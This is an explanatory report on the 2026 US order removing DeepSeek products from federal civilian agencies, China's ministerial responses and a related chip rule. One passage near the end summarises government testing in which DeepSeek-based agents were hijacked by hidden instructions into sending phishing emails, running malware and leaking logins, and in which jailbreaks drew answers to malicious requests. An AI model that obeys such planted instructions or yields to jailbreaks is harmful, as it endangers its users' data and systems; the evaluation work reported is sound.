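# China's 2026 threat of countermeasures over the US ban on DeepSeek

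## The US order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order that bars federal civilian agencies (executive-branch agencies outside the military and the intelligence services) from buying DeepSeek's products and directs them to remove any they already have. China's Commerce Ministry responded on 20 October by accusing Washington of using national security as a cover for containment and promising "all necessary measures" against acts that substantively harm China's interests. How much harm the order does, and to whom, depends on its wording and on how people get access to DeepSeek's models.

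### DeepSeek and open-weight models

DeepSeek makes large language models, AI systems that produce text or computer code in response to written prompts. The company drew worldwide attention with R1, which it announced on 20 January 2025 and said performed on a par with o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) lists later releases, including V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September.

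R1 is an open-weight model, which means that DeepSeek has published its weights. These weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training, and they make up most of a language model. Anyone with strong enough computers can download R1 and run it without going through DeepSeek. Many other developers keep their weights private and sell access to models that run on servers they control. DeepSeek released R1 and its code under the MIT licence, which allows people to use, alter and resell them without paying.

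Where a user's data goes depends on how they reach the model. Prompts typed into DeepSeek's app or website go to the company's own servers, and under its privacy policy DeepSeek collects, processes and stores personal data in China. If someone downloads R1 and runs it on their own computer, the prompts and answers stay there, barring a flaw in the software around the model. An American hosting company can also run the downloaded weights and sell access to them, in which case the prompts go to the host.

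Running the model locally still carries some risk, because a downloaded copy retains the effects of its training, including any tendency to write insecure code or give slanted answers to some questions. But the most familiar objection to DeepSeek, that Chinese authorities could obtain what Americans type into it, applies to the app and online service and very little to a downloaded copy. The order covers downloaded copies as well as the app and online service.

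### The law and the council behind it

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets certain officials exclude a supplier from federal purchasing and order its products removed. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the Act to a 2017 case in which DHS directed executive-branch agencies to stop using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Congress then set up a standing procedure for such cases, centred on the Federal Acquisition Security Council.

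The council draws its members from several agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes how it handles a case. Someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier or product to the council as a possible national security risk. The council reviews public and non-public information and may recommend exclusion, which stops new purchases, or removal, which takes existing products out of service. It cannot impose either one itself. The secretary of homeland security makes that decision for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier has only limited means of contesting an order.

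In DeepSeek's case, Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, was responsible for the decision. He issued the order after reviewing the council's recommendation and what the notice calls "affiliated evidence". He sent a copy to Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and management.

### What the order requires

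The text appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as document 2026-21447. The document consists of a notice signed by James Percival, the department's general counsel, and an appendix that reproduces the order, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes from it at length.

The order applies to federal civilian agencies, except for their national security systems and their systems for compartmented information, a category of closely held intelligence. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, "effective immediately after issuance of this Order". The exclusion covers individual contracts as well as the lists and online marketplaces from which officials choose what to buy, including agency-approved product lists. Agencies must also immediately remove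 products made by DeepSeek and its affiliates, and certain products from other companies, from their other systems unless they ask for an exception.

An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order being issued and give a "compelling justification", such as national interest or damage to the agency's ability to carry out mission-critical functions. It must also describe any other steps it could take to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps civilian agencies defend their networks, then approves or refuses the request in writing.

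Until removal is complete, the order encourages but does not require agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep fuller logs, tighten controls on outgoing data and flag unusual activity. The secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). EconoTimes also found no estimate of what removal will cost.

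Mullin's stated reasons mostly concern the service that DeepSeek hosts itself. Its servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide access to private companies' infrastructure. Users must provide personal information to open an account, and prompts from government staff or vendors could yield "actionable intelligence". Only one reason, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", would apply equally to a copy running on an American server. The order reports no confirmed breach, and it does not cite the accusation US security agencies had made in September 2026 that DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of American ones.

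### The dates

The order's cover gives 24 July 2026 as its "Original Release Date", and its restrictions took effect on issuance. DHS filed the notice for public inspection 87 days later, on 19 October, and the Federal Register published it on 20 October. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also treats it as a July order that came to light in October. However, Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the notice included a letter from Mullin ordering the exclusion on 26 June. EconoTimes noticed the discrepancy and found no explanation in the public order.

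The 60-day deadline for requesting exceptions, counted from 24 July, passed on 22 September, nearly four weeks before anyone outside the government could read the order. (Johnson describes the requirement as a request made 60 days in advance, but the order's wording is "within 60 days".) Agencies presumably had the order all summer, but their suppliers may not have. The public documents do not show whether any agency applied for an exception.

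### Products "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The least precise part of the order extends the removal duty to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Without wording like this, the order would have missed much of what it was meant to remove, because another company's software can contain an open-weight model without carrying a DeepSeek label.

Suppose a small American company sells document-search software to the Department of Agriculture. When an official asks about farm loans, the software passes the question to a copy of R1 that the company downloaded in 2025 and runs in a data centre in Virginia. The model reads the relevant files and writes an answer. DeepSeek has no contract with the company, receives no money from it and never sees the question. The order's concerns about Chinese servers and user accounts don't apply here, though its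 concern about faults hidden in the model might.

The software still falls under the removal duty on any natural reading, because the company is a third party that built the product around a DeepSeek model. The department had to remove the software from its systems once the order was issued, or apply to CISA for an exception by 22 September. The duty applies even though the servers are in Virginia, but the department could have cited their location as a mitigation in its application.

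The company has its own obligations under FAR 52.204-30, a federal contract clause from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for government purchasing. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that the clause forbids a contractor to supply a product covered by an applicable order, or to use one in performing the contract. Every three months the contractor must check SAM.gov, the government's online register for contractors, for new orders, and it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether an order covers anything it supplies or uses. If it finds something, it must report to the government within three business days and again within ten. A LexBlog guide to an earlier order under the same Act advised contractors to check first whether any of their work fell under the order, then whether they sold or used the supplier's products, and then whether that use related to their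 federal contracts, and the search-software company would have to answer yes to all three questions.

In practice the company would probably replace R1, perhaps with an American open-weight model. It could even switch to another Chinese model under this order, though other rules might prevent that. Johnson points out that DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI model the order names, although officials have voiced similar worries about Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi.

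Small changes to the example make the answer much less certain. If the company's programmers used DeepSeek as a coding assistant to write an ordinary accounting program, someone could fairly describe that program as "developed using" DeepSeek, even though it contains no AI. The answer is also unclear if the company trained its own small model on R1's answers, because that model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights but could not exist in that form without them. "Implementations" is no clearer, since it could mean running copies of a model, connections to DeepSeek's online service, or modified versions that other developers have released under new names.

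If the order covered every program that a DeepSeek assistant helped write, it would be nearly unenforceable, because finished code carries no reliable mark of how it was written. Agencies will more likely look for products that run a DeepSeek model or call DeepSeek's service. Even those are hard to find. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes this difficulty for third-party implementations in general.

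According to Bot Mutiny, the purchasing ban names DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the language on third parties appears only in the removal requirement. Read literally, this wording would let an agency buy the search software but require the agency to remove it at once, though agencies are unlikely to try this.

The contract clause has a similar weakness. It bars "use" of a covered product in performing a contract, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review complained in 2025 that contractors had to guess what that meant. It is unclear, for example, whether the company would breach the clause if its sales staff drafted emails with DeepSeek and one of the emails concerned the Agriculture contract.

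### The precedent: Acronis

The lawyers' complaint arose from the first published order under the Act, which concerned Acronis AG, a cybersecurity company based in Switzerland. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence posted the order on SAM.gov on 18 September 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), though other law firms give the date as 15 September. The order had been in force since 11 July and has no end date.

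Like the DeepSeek order, it requires both exclusion and removal and covers affiliated companies. It also was not made public until about two months after it took effect, so the long period without disclosure before October 2026 was not unique to DeepSeek or to China. A contractor could violate either order for weeks with no public way to learn that it existed.

The Acronis order binds the intelligence agencies and covers systems for compartmented information, which the DeepSeek order expressly leaves out. According to the SAM.gov entry reproduced in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, Acronis was excluded on the basis of information already given to the company in a notice, but the entry does not repeat that information. Mullin's DeepSeek order contains a summary of risks, with footnotes to DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security firm's analysis of the DeepSeek iPhone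 app. Outsiders can therefore check at least part of the argument against DeepSeek, while they had almost nothing to check in the Acronis case.

The DeepSeek order does not cover national security systems, but DeepSeek is restricted on some of them. Bot Mutiny, relaying a TechCrunch report, mentions a December 2025 law targeting DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a measure with the same target. The measure bans the DeepSeek application from those systems, requires the director of national intelligence to write standards for removing it, and makes exceptions for national security and research.

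### How much agencies used DeepSeek

The available evidence suggests that federal workers have made little use of DeepSeek. For its 2025 article *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*, FedScoop asked agencies about attempts to reach the company's services. The Department of Agriculture reported one attempt since January, which its filters had blocked. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, White House staff informally asked a number of agencies whether anyone was using it, and a former official told FedScoop that nothing significant came of the inquiry.

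By then many agencies had already blocked DeepSeek themselves. NASA did so in January 2025, as did the Transportation Department on 30 January, after some trouble finding all the web addresses involved. The Commerce Department banned DeepSeek on government devices. The Energy Department blocked it immediately and issued a memorandum in March allowing conditional exceptions for AI research at the national laboratories. A former Treasury official said the Treasury did not need to single out DeepSeek because its ordinary supply-chain rules would already have kept it out.

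The clearest case of DeepSeek use comes from the military, which the order does not cover. Defense Department employees connected their work computers to Chinese servers to use the chatbot for at least two days in January 2025 before the Pentagon cut off access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025).

These reports miss DeepSeek models that run inside contractors' products on American servers, because a filter that blocks DeepSeek's website only catches visits to the site. No agency has published a count of those models. The reports are also more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released stronger models since. Still, the direct loss to the company looks small. Agencies had mostly shut out the app long before Mullin's order, and a contractor that downloads R1 pays DeepSeek nothing, so removing the contractor's software costs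 DeepSeek no revenue. The agency and the contractor, which may well be American, pay for the removal.

The order does not bind private companies or other governments, but if they treat it as a warning, that could hurt DeepSeek more than the order's direct effects. Businesses and individuals in the United States remain free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

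### The Entity List and the two Chinese ministries

The DeepSeek order is separate from a harsher measure, the Entity List, which is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which US goods and technology may be exported only under licence. The order restricts what federal civilian agencies can get from DeepSeek, while listing would restrict the company's access to US exports, which could include the advanced chips it uses to train and run its models. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the US government had declined to list the company despite months of security reviews. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the version consulted here is a copy on a blog.

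Two Chinese ministries responded to the order. The Foreign Ministry conducts China's diplomacy and states the government's position at regular press briefings. At the 20 October briefing, its spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect the lawful interests of Chinese companies. The Commerce Ministry handles trade policy and export controls, which ban the export of listed goods or technologies or require a government licence for it. It also keeps the Unreliable Entity List of foreign companies that China may bar from trading with or investing in the country. When the Commerce Ministry threatens economic retaliation, it can therefore carry out several kinds itself.

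## What the Commerce Ministry said in October and November 2026

The Commerce Ministry replied to the DeepSeek order on the evening of 20 October, the day after DHS made it public. The reply followed a standard format for Chinese ministries, a written question from an unnamed reporter and an answer from an unnamed spokesperson. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国土安全部发布针对中国企业的联邦采购排除和移除命令通知答记者问* (2026), ends with a threat that at least two news reports shortened in a way that changed its meaning.

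### The DeepSeek statement

DeepSeek's name appears only in the question. The answer refers throughout to "Chinese AI companies", as if the order targeted the whole industry. The question leaves out the part of the order on third-party products.

The spokesperson first expressed "strong dissatisfaction" and "firm opposition", then defended Chinese AI in general. The spokesperson said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and that it protects data privacy through its Cybersecurity Law and its Personal Information Protection Law. The spokesperson also said that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries they operate in and are popular with users worldwide. These statements look like a reply to Mullin's concern about servers in China, but they don't address his main point, which was the Chinese government's access to what companies hold there.

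The ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, abusing administrative powers and politicizing trade and technology. It described the US approach as 借国家安全之名行打压遏制之实, roughly "suppression and containment in the name of national security." It also said that Washington had seriously harmed the lawful rights and interests of Chinese companies, upset fair competition and interfered with normal AI business between the two countries.

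The ministry then told Washington to correct its "wrong practice" immediately, stop suppressing Chinese companies and revoke the restrictions. Of these demands, only revoking the restrictions would be a specific official act. The secretary of homeland security must review the order by late July 2027, which could be an occasion to do so, but the ministry did not mention the review or set a date of its own.

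The ministry then softened its tone, asking Washington to carry out the "important consensus" between the two presidents and to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. It had already accused the United States of disregarding that consensus, though it did not say which commitment the order broke. Trump and Xi had agreed only in September to set up the dialogue, a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents that bear on national security. Neither was designed for complaints about government purchasing, but by mentioning the dialogue, the ministry presented the dispute as one the two governments could manage through talks.

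The ministry made the threat in the final sentence of its statement, saying China would follow developments closely and take "all necessary measures" to protect its legitimate rights and interests in response to "any act that substantively harms China's interests."

### What the condition leaves open

"Necessary measures" is a stock phrase that doesn't specify a tool, target or date, and adding "all" only widens the range of possible responses. The ministry had already promised "all necessary measures" over an American plan to investigate and possibly sanction Chinese AI companies, according to a July 2026 report linked in Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems, vows necessary measures* (2026).

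The condition attached to the phrase is harder to interpret. The ministry did not say whether the DeepSeek order already meets it. Earlier in the same answer, it said the order seriously harms the rights and interests of Chinese companies, but the condition concerns the interests of 中方, "the Chinese side", which is how officials usually refer to China or its government. If harm to Chinese companies counts as harm to the Chinese side, the order already meets the condition. The different wording could mean that it doesn't count, and the ministry's promise to keep watching developments suggests that it had later acts in mind.

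The ministry also did not say what would count as "substantively". If only lost revenue counts, the order probably falls short, because it costs DeepSeek little directly. If damage to the company's reputation also counts, or the precedent of a US department banning a Chinese AI developer by name, the ministry could say that the harm had occurred by 19 October.

The sentence also leaves open whose acts count. If the US Commerce Department put DeepSeek on the Entity List and cut it off from American technology, that would be an official act that clearly harmed the company. If an American cloud company stopped offering DeepSeek's models because the order had made its customers nervous, that could also harm DeepSeek, but it would not be an act of the American government. The words "any act" cover both cases. On this reading, the ministry could retaliate the next day or never and still be consistent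 with its statement.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), an English report from just before midnight, combined the DeepSeek statement with another that the ministry had issued that evening and ended with a promise to take all necessary measures, leaving out the condition. It also omitted the accusation that Washington uses security as a cover for containment. The opening lines of a Chinese round-up by Global Times, which the financial site 华尔街见闻 republished as *美接连出台措施限制中国人工智能企业*, instead applied the other statement's "otherwise" to both disputes. The longer English version in Global Times keeps the condition.

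### The sanctions over trade secrets

The other statement that evening was about US sanctions on five Chinese entities, which did not include DeepSeek. The State Department had imposed the sanctions on 19 October, the day DHS published the DeepSeek order, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. This January 2023 law requires sanctions on foreign people and organisations that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets.

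The case began with Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), prosecutors showed that he had copied more than 2,000 confidential pages about Google's AI technology to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. He founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in 2023 and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

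The five sanctioned firms include Zhisuan and Qiji Chuangtan, a Beijing venture capital firm better known as MiraclePlus, which gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists the other three as two MiraclePlus investment funds and a related partnership called Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan.

A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The dismissal weakens the case that Ding spied for a foreign government, but the sanctions law depends on theft of trade secrets and does not require espionage.

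The sanctions are far more severe than a purchasing ban. In *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) froze any property the MiraclePlus funds have under American jurisdiction, prohibited all transactions with them except imports of goods, and barred Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. This does direct and continuing harm to a venture capital firm that might want American investors, or even a dollar payment through an American bank.

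The ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the progress of Chinese AI companies came from long-term research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. This claim about the industry doesn't address the narrower allegation about Ding and the firms that backed him. *商务部新闻发言人就美以窃取商业秘密为由制裁中国企业答记者问* (2026), published by the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, does not mention the presidents' consensus or the AI dialogue. In its final sentence, the ministry urges the United States to correct its practice as soon as possible, "otherwise" China will take necessary measures in response.

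The word "otherwise" makes this threat more direct than the one over DeepSeek, even though the ministry left out the word "all". The threat applies if Washington leaves the sanctions in place, although "as soon as possible" sets no deadline. In the DeepSeek case, the ministry demanded that Washington revoke the order but attached no consequence to a refusal. The difference may reflect the greater damage from the sanctions. Or different officials may have drafted the two answers from the same few stock phrases and given the difference little thought.

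### The Foreign Ministry's reply

The Foreign Ministry had already given a more limited response at its regular afternoon briefing, where Mao Ning took a question about DeepSeek. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reported her reply more than five hours before Xinhua carried the Commerce Ministry's text. She objected in general terms to overstretching national security and promised only that China would "resolutely safeguard" its companies' rights and interests. In the remarks quoted by Xinhua and the Associated Press, she did not call on Washington to revoke the order or mention any measures.

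The two ministries probably did not disagree. Mao answered reporters a few hours after the news reached Beijing, while the Commerce Ministry had the rest of the day to prepare a written statement. The Commerce Ministry was also the more natural one to threaten economic retaliation, since it would carry it out. The ministries divided their roles the same way four weeks later, when both responded to a more damaging American measure.

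### The chip rule of 16 November

American export controls have long restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, which are used to train large models. But a developer in Hangzhou could rent Nvidia processors by the hour in a Malaysian data centre, send its training data and instructions over the internet, and download the finished model without the hardware entering China. This was legal, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*. Washington had, however, moved in May to close a related gap for the overseas units of Chinese companies.

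On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule aimed at such arrangements. It was an interim final rule, which let the department skip the usual public comment period. Its title refers to "remote access to American super intelligence technology". "Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for artificial intelligence, and the White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use it.

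Accounts of the rule give the same purpose but different terms. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes new limits on supplying chips to data centres in the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. He also quotes a passage about stopping *companies headquartered* in such countries from training advanced models on American chips. This fits the rental problem better, since the rented chips are outside those countries. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), reported that overseas data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China must obtain American licences within 90 days, with officials judging each application separately. Johnson applies the 90 days to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

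Another part of the rule, about which there is less doubt, requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

Losing the ability to rent the best chips would hurt Chinese developers much more than the DeepSeek order. A company can keep building models without US civilian agencies as customers, but without those chips it may have to train smaller models, wait longer for results or rely on Chinese processors. DeepSeek would face the same limits as its competitors if it rents chips abroad.

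### The answer of 17 November

The Commerce Ministry replied the next evening in a much shorter text, which 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) gives in full. In nearly the same words as in October, the ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and departing from the presidents' consensus, and said it was strongly dissatisfied and firmly opposed. It added that Washington was abusing export controls, meddling in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and disrupting the global supply of semiconductors.

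The ministry also asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation". It said that if the United States "insists on going its own way", China will take countermeasures (反制措施) and firmly defend its "sovereignty, security and development interests".

Earlier that day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun had called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", a critical Chinese term for applying American law to conduct outside the United States. He promised "necessary measures" to protect China's legitimate rights and interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

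| Ministry and date | American measure | Condition for a response | Promised response | Interests to be protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, 20 October | DeepSeek order | None stated | None stated | Rights and interests of Chinese companies |
| Commerce Ministry, 20 October | DeepSeek order | Any act that substantively harms China's interests | "All necessary measures" | China's legitimate rights and interests |
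| Commerce Ministry, 20 October | Trade-secret sanctions | Washington does not correct its practice | "Necessary measures" in response | Rights and interests of Chinese companies |
| Foreign Ministry, 17 November | Chip rule | None stated | "Necessary measures" | China's legitimate rights and interests |
| Commerce Ministry, 17 November | Chip rule | Washington "insists on going its own way" | "Countermeasures" | Sovereignty, security and development interests |

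Each ministry used stronger words about the chip rule than it had about DeepSeek. The Foreign Ministry went from promising generally to protect companies to promising measures. The Commerce Ministry went from "all necessary measures" to "countermeasures", a narrower but more threatening term. A necessary measure could be a diplomatic protest, a legal complaint or help for the affected company, while a countermeasure has to harm the other side's interests in response to something it did.

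The ministry did not use the word "countermeasures" in its October statement on DeepSeek. News reports of Chinese "countermeasures" over DeepSeek either paraphrase that statement loosely or confuse it with the threat over chips.

### How to read Chinese official warnings

Scholars have studied official Chinese warnings most closely in military crises. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study from the US military's National Defense University, compared what Beijing said with what it did in confrontations since 1949. They found a "carefully calibrated hierarchy" of official protests, authoritative comment in the press and statements by leaders. When a crisis continued and Beijing felt the other side was ignoring its interests, the warnings came from higher levels and moved from hints of force to explicit threats.

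Beijing followed this pattern before it entered the Korean War in 1950, and again before its war with India in 1962, its border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1968–69 and its attack on Vietnam in 1979. It also issued graded warnings in cases where it then held back, such as the US escalation in Vietnam between 1965 and 1968. Godwin and Miller conclude that the warnings were meant to deter the other side and, if that failed, to justify what China did next. Beijing typically said its opponent had left it no choice but to use force.

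The chip statement has a similar structure. The ministry offered talks and said it would retaliate only if Washington persisted, blaming Washington in advance for any retaliation. In the DeepSeek statement, it also offered talks, but its warning was much vaguer. Godwin and Miller also found that Beijing signalled more systematically when it saw a major military threat to an interest it valued highly. The list of interests in the November text is therefore notable, because "sovereignty, security and development interests" describes a problem for the state, while the trade-secret statement mentioned only companies' rights.

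The level of the speaker, the study's other measure, changed little between October and November, as all five statements came from ministry spokespeople. Press commentary did not raise the pressure over DeepSeek either. On 21 October Global Times interviewed Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's research academy. His remarks, which 华尔街见闻 carried, focus on the harm to Americans. He argued that users who lose their freedom to choose may end up with riskier tools, but in the article he proposes no Chinese response.

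This comparison has limits. War does enormous damage, so a government has strong reasons to warn repeatedly before starting one. The Commerce Ministry can open an investigation or hold up an export licence with far less at stake and without a series of warnings first. Godwin and Miller also write that Beijing's deterrence "apparently succeeded" when it issued warnings and then did not fight, but a bluff would look much the same from outside. Their study predates the US–China trade conflicts that began under Trump, which have given both governments far more practice at economic retaliation.

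Their work therefore supports taking changes in official wording seriously, especially when they appear in statements from the same ministry a few weeks apart. It doesn't show that "countermeasures" in a trade dispute is followed by action more often than "all necessary measures" is. Showing that would require comparing what the ministry said in earlier trade cases with what it then did.

### The meeting in Shenzhen and after

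Two days after the chip statement, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third summit of 2026. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two held hands and hugged briefly. Trump spoke of a "very special relationship" with Xi. Xi said that the two countries must "manage differences", a phrase the ministry had also used in its October appeal over DeepSeek. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

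BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary that names few sources, reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and on keeping the trade truce due to expire in January. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The dialogue that the Commerce Ministry had asked Washington to use in October was moving forward, but these agreements did not address which chatbots a civilian agency may buy.

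The summit did not remove the sources of friction. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the most likely strains on relations. Others, in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thought that Trump had gained little from the year's three meetings while Xi had strengthened his position. If they are right, Beijing had a reason not to spoil the meetings by retaliating over an order that did DeepSeek little harm. But Beijing might equally have decided to retaliate and been waiting until the summit ended.

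It is unclear whether Beijing had taken any step by early December that it tied to the DeepSeek order. The ministry announced none on 20 October and did not mention DeepSeek in its November threat. China's draft list of AI technologies for export control came out on 16 October, three days before the order was published, so it cannot have been a response to the publication. Later measures will be harder to judge, because Chinese officials can delay a licence or start an inquiry into an American company without citing the order, and outsiders would then have only the timing as evidence.

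## Security measure or containment: the dispute over the ban's grounds

The Commerce Ministry alleges that the security reasons given for the DeepSeek order are a cover and that the order's real purpose is to hold back Chinese AI. Either claim could be true without the other. Officials may have sound security reasons for a ban and also welcome the damage to a foreign competitor. They may also respond to a real risk with a ban much broader than the risk requires.

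### Washington's case

The American argument is strongest for the service that DeepSeek hosts itself. If a federal employee pastes a list of loan applicants into the app, the list goes to servers in China. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so DeepSeek might have to hand the list over. The order cites no case in which this happened, but a transfer inside China would be almost impossible to detect from the United States. A government choosing suppliers can reasonably consider what another state could force them to do.

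The app has weaknesses of its own. The order, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, warns that DeepSeek's service may "digitally fingerprint users", which means recognising a device by its combination of settings. It also cites research that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone app. When Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in February 2025, its governor cited studies that had found the company's software sending data unencrypted, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. Anyone controlling a network between the phone and the server could read such data, so the risk was not limited to the Chinese state.

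The most detailed public evidence on the models themselves comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI testing body within the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

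NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* measured how well AI agents resist "agent hijacking". An agent is a model that can act, for example by sending email or running programs, and an attacker hijacks it by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models, though this ratio does not show how often the attacks succeeded. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

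CAISI also tried jailbreaking, in which the user words a request to get around a model's safeguards. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In a third set of tests, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Other governments acted on similar worries well before Mullin. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, citing data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times. Seoul had less reason than Washington to protect American AI companies, so its decision is some evidence that the concern about data is sincere. Within the United States, Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes restrictions by the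 executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also have kept other Chinese models off state devices.

Virginia's ban is narrower than the federal one. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 46* (2025) bars DeepSeek's chatbot app and any other DeepSeek app from state equipment and networks. This covers the app on an employee's phone, but it does not clearly cover an American company's software that contains a copy of R1.

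### Beijing's case

The ministry called the American measures discriminatory. The order does single out one Chinese company, but that is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems, because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act deals with suppliers one at a time, and the first published order under it named a Swiss company.

The choice of DeepSeek is harder to explain, and the public documents give no reason for it. Alibaba and Moonshot AI are also subject to Chinese law, so the order's argument about state access would apply to any service they run on servers in China. The council may have received a complaint about DeepSeek first, or chosen the best-known company.

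Beijing has a better argument that the order is too broad, because it also covers American products that send nothing to China. Removing those products does nothing to keep federal data from Chinese officials.

The order also came alongside many other US measures. The State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over trade secrets on the day DHS published the order. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) also lists the long-standing restrictions on advanced chips and a Federal Communications Commission decision to bar imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, which observers saw as aimed at China. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, sees a coordinated strategy with three parts: stopping Chinese companies from learning from American models, building American open models, and making Chinese models costly and politically risky for American companies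 to use. Procurement bans and congressional investigations would serve the third part.

Ma made this argument to Global Times, a state-run newspaper. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) also reports Ma's view that the order will substantially raise AI costs for agencies and their contractors. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told the newspaper that earlier American restrictions had failed to stop Chinese technology from spreading and had hurt American innovation. The article gives the example of Intel, which had asked for an exception to the robot ban because, it said, no proven American alternative met its needs and replacing its machines would take years.

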